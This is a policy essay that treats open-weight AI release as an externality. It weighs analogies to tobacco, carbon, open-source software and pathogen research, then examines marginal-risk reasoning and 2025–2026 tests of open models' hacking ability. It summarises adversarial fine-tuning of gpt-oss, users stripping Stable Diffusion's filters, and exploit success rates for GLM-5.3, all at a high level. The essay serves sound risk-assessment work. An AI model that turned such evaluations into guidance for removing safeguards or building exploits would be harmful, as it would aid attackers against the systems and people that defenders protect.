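Cigarettes and coal enrich their sellers while other people bear much of the harm. Critics of AI companies have used both comparisons, but no prominent figure in the dispute over open weights seems to have applied either to the release of weights. Advocates of release prefer to compare it to open-source software, and some critics compare it to research on dangerous pathogens. The choice of comparison matters because each suggests a different remedy. Governments tax pollution and discourage smoking, but they put few restrictions on programmers, and they have occasionally asked biologists to keep their methods secret.

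### Tobacco

Tobacco companies keep the profits from cigarettes, while smokers, their families and health services bear the cost of smoking-related illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention attributes more than 480,000 American deaths a year to smoking, including about 41,000 from secondhand smoke.

The companies also hid what they knew. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette makers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss research that might lead the government to curb smoking. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) recounts that they decided to ask for more evidence rather than attack the findings directly. In 2006, a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking.

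By then the tobacco companies had paid for some of the damage. American states had sued to recover what they spent on treating sick smokers, and in November 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 of them for about $206 billion over 25 years. Each year's payment depends on how many cigarettes the companies sell. Right after settling, the companies raised their prices by about 45 cents a pack, so smokers covered much of the cost.

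People who compare AI with tobacco are usually thinking of how tobacco companies concealed the dangers of their products. Milmo (2025), in *AI firms must confront risks 'or repeat tobacco's mistakes'*, reported that Dario Amodei had urged other AI companies to be open about the dangers of their products or risk repeating the errors of cigarette and opioid makers. Tim Kendall, once Facebook's director of monetization, told a congressional committee in 2020, "We took a page from Big Tobacco's playbook" (quoted in a Tech Policy Press article on technology companies' lobbying). Neither he nor Amodei was talking about open weights.

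The charge of concealment doesn't fit open release well. Kayser-Bril argues that large AI companies behave quite unlike cigarette makers, because they advertise the future risks of their products instead of casting doubt on those risks. Publishing weights also lets outsiders test the model, although the developer can still keep its own safety results private.

The harms fall on different people too. Most people who die from smoking were smokers, who got some pleasure from cigarettes and had at least some choice about buying them. In *The Taxes of Sin*, Manning and colleagues (1989) calculated that the cigarette taxes of the time probably covered the costs American smokers imposed on others, partly because smokers paid into pensions they did not live to collect. Someone who uses an open model to attack a hospital's computers harms people who had no part in releasing or using the model. In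 this respect, open release is a clearer case of an externality than tobacco.

Tobacco's harm is far easier to prove than harm from open-weight models. Smoking is so common, and kills so many people, that researchers can compare large groups of smokers and non-smokers and count the extra deaths. Serious misuse of AI is much rarer, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used.

A cigarette also does harm when a customer uses it as the seller intended, whereas a model causes the gravest kinds of harm only if somebody decides to commit a crime with it. Guns are closer to AI in this respect. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* quotes a slogan that supporters of open weights adapted from the American gun debate, "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". Because nearly every cigarette does some harm, a government can improve public health by making all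 of them more expensive. But a tax that cut the use of open models by a tenth would mostly deter hospitals, students and programmers, and might not deter any determined attackers.

There would also be little to tax, since open models still bring in only about 4% of the money, according to an article by Mozilla's technology chief in Tech Policy Press. The 1998 settlement could tie payments to sales because the tobacco companies sold every pack, but the developer of an open model may earn nothing from a download.

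### Carbon emissions

When a power station burns coal, the carbon dioxide spreads through the atmosphere and adds to warming everywhere. The station's owner bears only a tiny share of the damage, and no farmer can trace a failed harvest to that station.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of published lists of AI risks, includes an earlier comparison between profit-focused AI developers and the fossil fuel industry. The comparison concerns AI's side effects in general, from pollution to misinformation. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God*, which supports open weights, uses a similar comparison for the opposite purpose. It describes AI as an economically useful commodity, like oil, and argues against restricting access to it. The comparison is awkward for that argument because burning oil is a standard example of an externality.

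The classic remedy is for governments to tax activities that harm other people and subsidise those that benefit them, as the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou proposed in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Suppose that each tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage and the government charges $100 for it. A factory that can avoid emitting a tonne for $60 will do so. A factory that would have to spend $150 will pay the tax instead, which is also better for society. The government needs to know only the damage from a tonne, not either factory's costs.

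The tax can be lower if decision-makers already care about the damage. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) derives a correction of (1 − κ)z per unit for well-informed buyers who share the same degree of moral concern, where z is the harm or benefit from each unit and κ (kappa), between 0 and 1, is the strength of that concern. Similarly, a developer that already bears 2% of the harm from a release would need to pay for only the other 98%.

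In the earlier invented example, that charge would be $490 million. On its own, it would stop both versions of the release, including the one that would benefit society. Pigou's full remedy would add a subsidy equal to the users' gain. The developer would then expect to lose $100 million in the first version and make $300 million in the second, the same as society, so it would release the model only in the second. To set the two payments, however, the government would need reliable figures for the risk and benefit of each release.

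Ronald Coase, in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), questioned whether taxes are always necessary. If a factory's smoke bothers one neighbour, the two can bargain: the neighbour might pay the factory to install a filter or, if the law gives the neighbour a right to clean air, the factory might pay for permission to pollute. When bargaining costs nothing, they will find the cheaper solution whichever of them has the legal right. But Coase stressed that bargaining is usually costly. With carbon it is hopeless, because the victims number in the billions and many are not yet born. The possible victims of an open model cannot bargain either, since nobody knows before an attack who they will be.

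Coase also pointed out that preventing harm to one party harms the other. Stopping the smoke protects the neighbour but hurts the factory. In the same way, keeping a model closed protects possible victims but hurts people who would have used it well.

### When another country carries on

Carbon leakage occurs when one country restricts emissions and some of its production moves to a country that does not. The restriction still helps if, as most estimates suggest, less than half of the saved emissions reappear abroad. The European Union tries to limit leakage by charging importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement.

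Something similar can happen with open models. While delaying gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks. It published the weights after concluding that they were not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. One company's caution may therefore achieve little when others can publish something similar. This example is not strictly leakage, though, because OpenAI's delay probably didn't cause the other releases.

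In one way the problem is worse for weights than for carbon. A foreign steelworks must burn more coal to make each extra tonne of steel, whereas one foreign release can supply the whole world. If the released model is good enough, it can undo everything that restraint elsewhere achieved, except the delay. A border charge would not help much, because downloads do not go through customs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists capable open developers in France and the United Arab Emirates as well as China, so an agreement between the United States and China might not be enough either.

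### What a tonne has that a release lacks

Economists can put an approximate price on a tonne of carbon dioxide. The US Environmental Protection Agency's central estimate in 2023 was about $190, nearly four times the government's figure from two years earlier. Though heavily revised, the estimate gives policymakers a starting point for a tax. The basic analysis in *Moral Consumers and the Environment* assumes that damage adds up unit by unit and that the authorities can observe how harmful each unit is. Both assumptions are reasonable for small amounts of carbon.

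Neither holds for a release. A second tonne of carbon does about as much damage as the first, but a second model with the same abilities may add almost no harm, because attackers already have the first one. Regulators also can't observe the harm in advance. Faivre and Cen point out that electricity and water are practical to tax at data centres because utilities already measure them. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) similarly suggests taxing AI companies' electricity, carbon emissions or computation. These proposals treat AI as a literal source of emissions, and there is no equivalent way to meter misuse.

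Open release also differs from carbon emission in who benefits. A coal plant mostly benefits its owner and the customers who pay for its electricity, while an open release greatly benefits people who never pay the developer. A policy borrowed from pollution control would therefore tend to restrict open release too much.

### Why rare catastrophes are hard to price

The usual way to compare costs and benefits is to multiply the size of each possible harm by its probability and add up the results. This works poorly when much of the danger comes from events too rare to have left a record.

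Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, examined the problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that costs $1 billion, and each tenfold increase in size makes a disaster a hundred times less likely. The first disaster adds $10 million to the expected harm, one ten times as large adds $1 million, and the next adds $100,000. The total is about $11 million, and the largest disasters add little to it.

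Now suppose that each tenfold increase in size makes a disaster only ten times less likely. Then every step adds another $10 million, and the total keeps growing for as long as the analyst includes larger disasters. Such a distribution has a fat tail. Weitzman argued that uncertainty about the climate system makes the tail fatter, because we have too little experience of extreme warming to rule out the worst cases. People also value each dollar more when they are poor, so losses in a ruined world would count for even more. His "dismal theorem" is that, under his assumptions, the expected loss has no upper limit unless the analyst imposes one, and the answer then depends heavily on where that limit is set.

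The invented release had a 0.1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. If it also had a 0.01% chance of causing $5 trillion, the expected harm would double, and society's expected gain of $300 million in the second version would become an expected loss of $200 million. Nobody could confirm or rule out a chance that small from existing records of AI misuse. Commey's model does not solve this problem, because it takes the cost of a catastrophe as an input.

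Being able to imagine a catastrophe does not by itself justify keeping models closed. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that Weitzman's result holds only under special assumptions about probabilities and people's aversion to risk. Weitzman's reasoning can also support open release, because if a few companies or a government gained lasting control through closed AI, that could also be a rare and enormous harm. CSET quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the dangers of proprietary AI are "considerably higher than any imagined catastrophe" from misuse of open models. Meta was publishing open models at the time, but the argument does not depend on its interests.

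Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a different objection, based on its writers' experience of the climate debate. They distrust precise-looking estimates of catastrophe and want analysts to examine how a disaster would happen, since new risks usually resemble old ones. This is good advice, though it works better for hacking, which has a long record, than for an unprecedented event such as an engineered pandemic.

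Smaller disasters might also give a warning. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI would make bioterrorists twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and that governments would react strongly to the first few deaths. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists is zero. The essay concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that none might occur while a warning would still help.

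Open weights make that weakness more serious. An alarmed government can close a power station to stop its emissions, but it cannot retrieve copies of an open model that has already been released, only forbid the next release. The argument from early warnings is therefore fairly persuasive for models that could at worst help with small attacks, and much less so for a model that could already help with a very large one.

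### Open-source software

Advocates of open weights usually begin by comparing them with open-source software. The July letter that Microsoft published opens with the programmers of the 1980s who shared their code when others thought progress required secrecy. Their successors' work now supports most of the internet and many US military systems. Mark Zuckerberg has compared Llama with Linux, the open operating system that runs most web servers and, through Android, most phones. Chatham House, a British policy institute, cites browsers and operating systems as markets where open alternatives challenged dominant companies.

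Much of the comparison with open-source software is sound. Both software and weights cost almost nothing to copy, and strangers can use either in ways its makers never considered. Open-source software can be dangerous too. Metasploit, an open toolkit for testing whether a computer system is easy to break into, is useful to both security staff and criminals, and few people now think its publication was a mistake.

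Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, explain how open-weight models differ from open-source software. Open-source programmers improve a project in two main ways. They can propose changes to the original, as Intel and AMD regularly do so that Linux works well on their chips, or they can take the code in a new direction, as Apple did when it built the core of its Mac and iPhone systems partly from open code. Both require the source code, which a programmer can read and rebuild. A model's weights are more like a finished cake, from which nobody can reliably recover the recipe. Outsiders can fine-tune the model, but without the training data they can't rebuild it or correct a flaw at its origin.

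This weakens the claim that openness makes AI safer because many people can find and repair its faults. Outsiders can find faults in an open model, but they are often less able to explain or repair them. Nobel and colleagues add that the same limitation may reduce misuse, since criminals can't easily rebuild the model either. According to an Astral Codex Ten essay, some early opponents of OpenAI's original plan to be open, including the essay's author, feared that anyone with a published system could become a leading laboratory. In practice, people who download weights can use a model but cannot easily build a better one.

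The good record of open-source software is also very weak evidence about whether an AI model could help somebody make a weapon. In a passage that CSET quotes, the Centre for the Governance of AI accepts that open-sourcing has "historically provided substantial net benefits" but argues that some highly capable future models may be an exception. An ordinary program does roughly what its programmers wrote it to do, whereas a general model can help with tasks its developer never tested.

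The way security researchers disclose software flaws may be a better guide to releasing models than software itself. Researchers often report a flaw privately to the manufacturer and publish it after the manufacturer has had time to fix it. Commey cites Arora, Telang and Xu, who calculated how long this delay should be, and applies the same reasoning to giving selected defenders a model before everyone else. But a software flaw usually has a specific fix, whereas a powerful model may expose weaknesses in thousands of systems at once.

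### Dangerous pathogen research

Chatham House reports that a *Financial Times* opinion piece compared machine learning with pathogen research, which Chatham House describes as "premised on mitigating risk at any cost". Pathogen research has historically been less cautious than that description suggests.

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each led a team that altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December an American advisory board recommended that the journals leave out details that would let others repeat the work. Supporters of publication replied that health officials needed to know which mutations to watch for. After reviewing revised versions, the board changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full that year.

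The case shares most of the features of open release that tobacco and carbon lack. The information could help strangers, who would pay the scientists nothing for it. It could also help someone commit a terrible crime, though the chance was small and nobody could measure it. Once the papers were out, no one could withdraw them. Another laboratory might have published similar work anyway, so secrecy might only have delayed the information's release.

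Unlike Fouchier and Kawaoka, who stood to gain mainly in reputation, an AI developer may expect a large commercial return. A reader of their papers would still have needed a laboratory and considerable skill, whereas a model can answer questions and help correct mistakes. An editor can also cut a few dangerous paragraphs from a paper and leave the rest intact. Removing a dangerous ability from a model without damaging useful ones is much harder, particularly in biology and computer security, where the same knowledge serves both attack and defence.

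An outside board also reviewed the H5N1 papers before publication, though it could only advise. AI developers can usually skip such a review. The pathogen comparison supports giving someone independent a chance to object, but not a general ban, since biologists publish nearly all their research without such review.

No single comparison suits every open model. A small model that translates documents has much more in common with Linux than with an altered pathogen. The pathogen comparison becomes more useful as a model gets better at helping people cause mass harm, and it applies only to the model's dangerous abilities. The carbon comparison best shows what happens when one country shows restraint and another does not. The tobacco comparison is the least useful of the four, except as a warning about companies that hide their test results.

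| Comparison | Who suffers the harm | Through whom | How measurable it is | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Mostly smokers, and some people near them | The smoker | Easily, because illness is frequent | Sales can stop and quitting lowers the risk, but much of the illness is permanent |
| Carbon emissions | People everywhere, including future generations | Nobody else; the emission itself does the damage | Roughly for each tonne, poorly for extreme warming | Emissions can stop, but much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries |
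| Open-source software | Users of faulty programs and victims of attacks | Criminals, or nobody if the program simply fails | Fairly well for known faults and attacks | Developers can repair faults but cannot recall copies |
| Pathogen research | Possibly people everywhere | Someone who misuses the findings, or a laboratory accident | Hardly at all for the worst cases | Nobody can withdraw published methods |
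| Open-weight release | Victims of attacks, possibly in very large numbers | Someone who misuses the model | Partly for fraud and hacking, hardly at all for catastrophes | Nobody can recall copies, though better defences may limit later harm |

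## If dangerous capabilities are already available, does one more release matter?

Advocates of open release have a good reply to the externality argument. They say a developer should be responsible only for the harm its release adds. A criminal gains nothing from a new open model if a search engine, an older open model or a closed model with easily bypassed safeguards offers the same help. If the added harm is close to zero, it hardly matters that the developer bears little of it, and blocking the release would deprive users of its benefits while preventing little harm.

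Many specialists now favour judging openness by its marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the survey by Bengio and colleagues, noted a "high-level consensus" on this approach. Specialists agree much less about what to compare a release with.

### Measuring what a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and 23 colleagues, sets out a six-step method for analysing threats, adapted from computer security. Many of the 25 worked at universities, and a few worked at Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla's AI company, which all had an interest in open models. One of the paper's examples is the use of AI to find software flaws automatically.

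The analyst first describes the threat and who could be behind it, in this case anyone from a lone hacker to a state agency. The analyst then establishes how large the risk would be without open models. It was already considerable, because attackers have long used "fuzzers", programs that feed software strange inputs until something breaks. Defenders also have to worry about every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. The third step covers existing defences, such as layers of protection that stop one flaw from exposing everything, and rewards for people who report flaws.

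The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models increase the risk. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model to automate this work. It was also unclear whether closed models were much safer. ChatGPT and Meta's open Llama 2 both found a known flaw in the same piece of code. A company that receives such a request cannot easily tell an attacker from a programmer checking their own work.

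The fifth step is to consider how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. The sixth step is to state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improved models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

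They concluded that the marginal risk from the models of early 2024 was low. That conclusion could become wrong if any of those assumptions failed.

The same method can also yield arguments against release. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to sexual images made by altering photographs of real people without their consent, and found considerable marginal risk and few promising defences. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models made it much easier. One person can fine-tune a model to depict a particular victim, and others can then use it without special skill. The developer of a closed image generator can try to block these requests, but many open generators run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically contain them.

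### What the early studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies, each on a different misuse, against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing, in which a criminal sends an email tailored to one victim, described the threat clearly but did not examine whether AI-written emails would get past existing email filters. Musser's study of disinformation showed that AI could make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the probably larger cost of distributing it through fake accounts. A study of biological weapons by Gopal and colleagues did not compare the model's help with what people could find online.

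The exception was Thiel and colleagues' study of AI-generated child sexual abuse images. They estimated how common such images were, traced most of them to the open image model Stable Diffusion, and examined the weaknesses of several possible defences.

Kapoor and colleagues said only that the other six studies had not demonstrated an increase in risk, not that they were wrong. A release could still add risk that the studies failed to demonstrate, so these gaps did not prove the advocates right. The six steps also leave out the benefits of release and any danger that nobody has thought of yet.

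### If a rival would publish anyway

The advocates' case is stronger if it includes models that will exist soon. Suppose a model would cause $300 million of expected harm a year once its weights were public. If a rival would publish a comparable model four months later, keeping the first one closed would prevent only four months of that harm, or $100 million.

This calculation depends on the average delay, which may be much longer than the most likely delay. If there is a 70% chance that a rival publishes in four months and a 30% chance that nobody does for two years, the average delay is ten months (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 24). The release then accounts for $250 million of harm.

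If the rival's model would serve users equally well four months later, the first release adds only four months of benefit as well as four months of harm. This reduces the net loss from a harmful release but doesn't turn it into a gain. Suppose the model does $240 million of good and $300 million of harm a year. Over four months, that is $80 million of good and $100 million of harm, a net loss of $20 million.

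The argument also assumes that attackers would find the rival's model just as useful. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine a similar claim, that a company can safely weaken its safeguards once a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. They say that for misuse, this requires at least that attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. For example, a terrorist might try a famous model and never learn that an obscure one was more helpful. Some accidental harms, such as bad medical advice, also grow with the number of people using unsafe models, even if those models are equivalent.

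*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes a broader objection. It describes a hypothetical laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and says that another equally careless laboratory would be no excuse. That is true, but it is not a good argument against considering marginal risk, because the two laboratories' accidents are separate. Together they create a risk of almost 2% a month, and each adds nearly its full 1%. A second open model adds much less risk if everyone who might misuse it would have been just as successful with the first.

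### How small additions accumulate

Even if developers correctly measure how much risk each release adds, the total can grow without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a release is acceptable if it raises the existing risk by less than 10%, and ten releases in a row each raise it by 5%. All ten pass, but each starts from the level the previous one reached, so the risk ends up about 63% higher than at the start (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). The tenth release alone adds almost 8% of the original risk, though it counts as only 5% under the developers' rule.

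According to the LessWrong post, a developer can also get around such a limit by taking smaller steps. A model that raised the risk by 20% would exceed the limit, but four successive versions that each raised it by 4.7% would pass and add about the same total. Several developers can also do this at once. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total risk rises by about 10%.

Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, calls it "risk creep". European transport regulators also compare new systems with old ones, but they avoid this problem by requiring a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing ones, so the standard stays the same or improves. If AI developers instead accept a small increase in risk with each release and treat the result as the new baseline, the standard gets steadily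 weaker.

One solution is to compare every release with the same starting point. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and recommends that they state clearly which one they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. In the example above, a fixed baseline would have stopped the second release, which took the total increase to 10.25%.

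But a fixed baseline can be unfair to developers who release later. If two companies have already pushed the total past the limit, a third could not release even a model that added nothing to it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that fixed standards could handicap careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Its members have an obvious interest in making that argument, but the problem is real.

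It makes more sense to measure both the risk each release adds and the total risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. It recommends comparing each release with existing tools and models, and periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes open models and would benefit from lenient rules.

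### Who chooses the baseline

Developers currently tend to choose the baseline themselves, and OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show how much this choice can matter. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned for harm with three Chinese open models and OpenAI's closed o3. It concluded that gpt-oss posed "minimal marginal risk" compared with existing open models. Özcan and colleagues objected that this approach relied on "a moving target" and internal rules, without external oversight.

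Wallace and colleagues say they gave more weight to added harm than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because nobody can do much about an open model after its release. But the same fact could justify a stricter limit on total risk, since nobody can undo a series of small mistakes either.

Two of OpenAI's choices skewed the comparison in opposite directions. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models for harm, so they looked less dangerous than they could be, and gpt-oss appeared to add more. Correcting this would strengthen OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI also used a version of o3 that did not refuse harmful requests, to represent an attacker who could get around all of o3's safeguards. If real attackers were less successful, they had less help available than the comparison assumed, and gpt-oss could have added more.

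The criticism that OpenAI measured against a moving target is only partly fair, because OpenAI did not rely only on what rivals had already published. Its own safety policy set a threshold for "High" capability, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below it. The fine-tuned gpt-oss performed worse than o3 overall.

METR (2025), an outside organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed OpenAI's methods and made 17 recommendations. But OpenAI asked only for test improvements it could make within 14 business days. The review could help OpenAI measure the risk better, but it did not cover how much added risk was acceptable.

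OpenAI was not unusual in considering its competitors' models. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety policies had indicated that they might take rivals' models into account. Companies often know little about a rival's safeguards and have an incentive to underestimate them. Comparisons between open models are easier to check because anyone can test the weights. If developers had to submit their claims that a new release adds nothing to what is already available, an outside reviewer could verify many of them.

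### The excuse that works for everyone

The replacement argument can be correct for each developer and still lead to a bad result for all of them. A commenter on the LessWrong post gave an extreme example about building superintelligent AI, but the arithmetic applies equally to publishing weights. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and whichever succeeds first has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. The total chance of disaster is 89.28%. If one developer stops, it falls by only 2.88 percentage points, to 86.4%. Stopping alone would therefore make little difference, but if all three stopped, the danger from all of them would disappear.

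Williams and colleagues give a similar example from asbestos mining. A worker develops a fatal disease after working at five mines, and exposure at any two of them would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator can argue that its own precautions would not have saved the worker. Some courts would hold all five operators liable anyway, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a death they caused together.

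A rival's future release may also not be inevitable. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, Interconnects' *gpt-oss*, a newsletter article arguing that fears about open models had been overblown, suggested that releases by Meta and Chinese companies had made it easier for OpenAI to follow. If so, a developer that publishes because it expects its rivals to do the same may be giving them a reason to publish.

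Advocates can rightly reply that this is an argument for a common rule, and that a company acting alone may lose customers without making anyone safer. But a company that makes this argument should support a reasonable common rule. Anthropic recognised this for its own safeguards in its May 2025 policy, which allowed it to weaken them if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones, but said it would then acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to reduce it.

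### When the marginal-risk defence succeeds

The defence succeeds when the people who might misuse the new model can already download another that is as capable after fine-tuning, about as easy to run and good at the same dangerous tasks. Keeping the new model closed would then prevent very little harm, even if the total risk was already too high. Governments would still have reason to act on that total risk, but it would be a poor reason to single out the latest developer.

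The argument that one more release adds little risk fails when a model is the first to make a dangerous ability available. Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, was one of the first image generators of its kind that the public could download, and users easily removed its filters. Kapoor and colleagues note that even perfect safeguards on future image models would not stop people misusing the old ones. The developer of a later image model can therefore argue that people already have Stable Diffusion, but Stable Diffusion's own developer had a much weaker case for saying that similar models were already available.

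A closed model's developer can monitor users and close accounts, so the model is a fair comparison for an open release only to the extent that attackers can get past those controls. Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive checks for open releases that exceed the best closed models, and lighter checks for those that only match them. This seems too lenient if the closed models' safeguards work, since an open model that matches them could still be the first that criminals can use without supervision. Comparing general ability is also not enough. Amazon's tests showed that open models can lead in one field and trail far behind in another, so a model that trails overall could still lead in a dangerous one.

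Many releases will fall in between, a few months ahead of the next comparable open model. The developer is then responsible for the harm the release adds during those months. The benefits might justify four extra months of slightly better phishing emails, but probably not four extra months in which a model could help someone start a pandemic.

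## What have tests of recent open models found?

The harm a release adds depends first on what the model can do. Outside testers have measured models' hacking skills much more thoroughly than their biology skills, because a computer can check whether a simulated break-in worked, while a biology experiment needs people, a laboratory and weeks of work.

### Hacking ability

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of the hacking abilities of open and closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. The easiest would suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the eight hardest would normally need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in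 June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as a closed model released five months before it.

AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. It estimated that the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put leading open models four to seven months behind the closed frontier. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

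The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading closed models for hacking. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it used only a few networks. None of them had security staff defending it, so a real, well-defended company would be harder to attack. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them.

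The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude, which might partly compensate for V4-Pro's weaker performance.

AISI sells no models, though its job is to look for security risks. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar estimate. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which had been released four months earlier. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and compared it with closed models after arranging for their outer safeguards, such as filters, to be switched off. The closed models' scores therefore show what those models can do without these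 safeguards, which is more than an ordinary customer can get from them.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: progress towards working attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: difficult security puzzles solved | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified: public programming problems | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
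| PortBench: private programming problems | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

The two programming tests suggest why public test scores can overstate a model's ability. GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, whose problems are public, but 36 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. A model can do well on a public test because its training data included the problems, though PortBench may also be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had described GLM-5.2 as a rival to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at carrying out long tasks, but CAISI scored it below both on all four tests.

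CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which wants American AI companies to succeed. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates", according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*. CAISI also claimed at the time that American models were cheaper, after comparing DeepSeek's very large V3.1 with the much smaller GPT-5-mini. These are reasons to check CAISI's work, but AISI's separate tests support CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2.

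Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because it considered the model so capable.

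On 17 September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking so far, about four months behind the best American models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Some of those American models were available only to customers their developers had vetted, whereas anyone could download GLM-5.3. In October Epoch AI estimated a longer lag in cyber capabilities, of six to seven months, probably because the two organisations average different tests.

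### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

Anthropic published a more alarming study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on 29 September. It compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders in April because of its hacking ability. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56.

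That is 12.2% against 13.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On 100 tasks from Anthropic's own test, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%. The open models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did not succeed at any, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Even the gap between four successes and none could partly be luck, so the ExploitBench result is better evidence.

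An attacker can try more than once, which raises the chance of success above 12.2%. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 73% of the time (1 − 0.878^10). The real chance is probably lower, because some flaws are much harder than others and a model that fails on a hard one will often fail again.

Anthropic's researchers also worked alongside the model. In one session, a researcher spent less than an hour guiding GLM-5.3 over a day, and it found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and built a working exploit. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from flaws that were already public. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40. These sessions suggest that GLM-5.3 can save a skilled person a lot of time. They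 are much weaker evidence of how it would help beginners, who may not know which target to choose or when the model has gone wrong.

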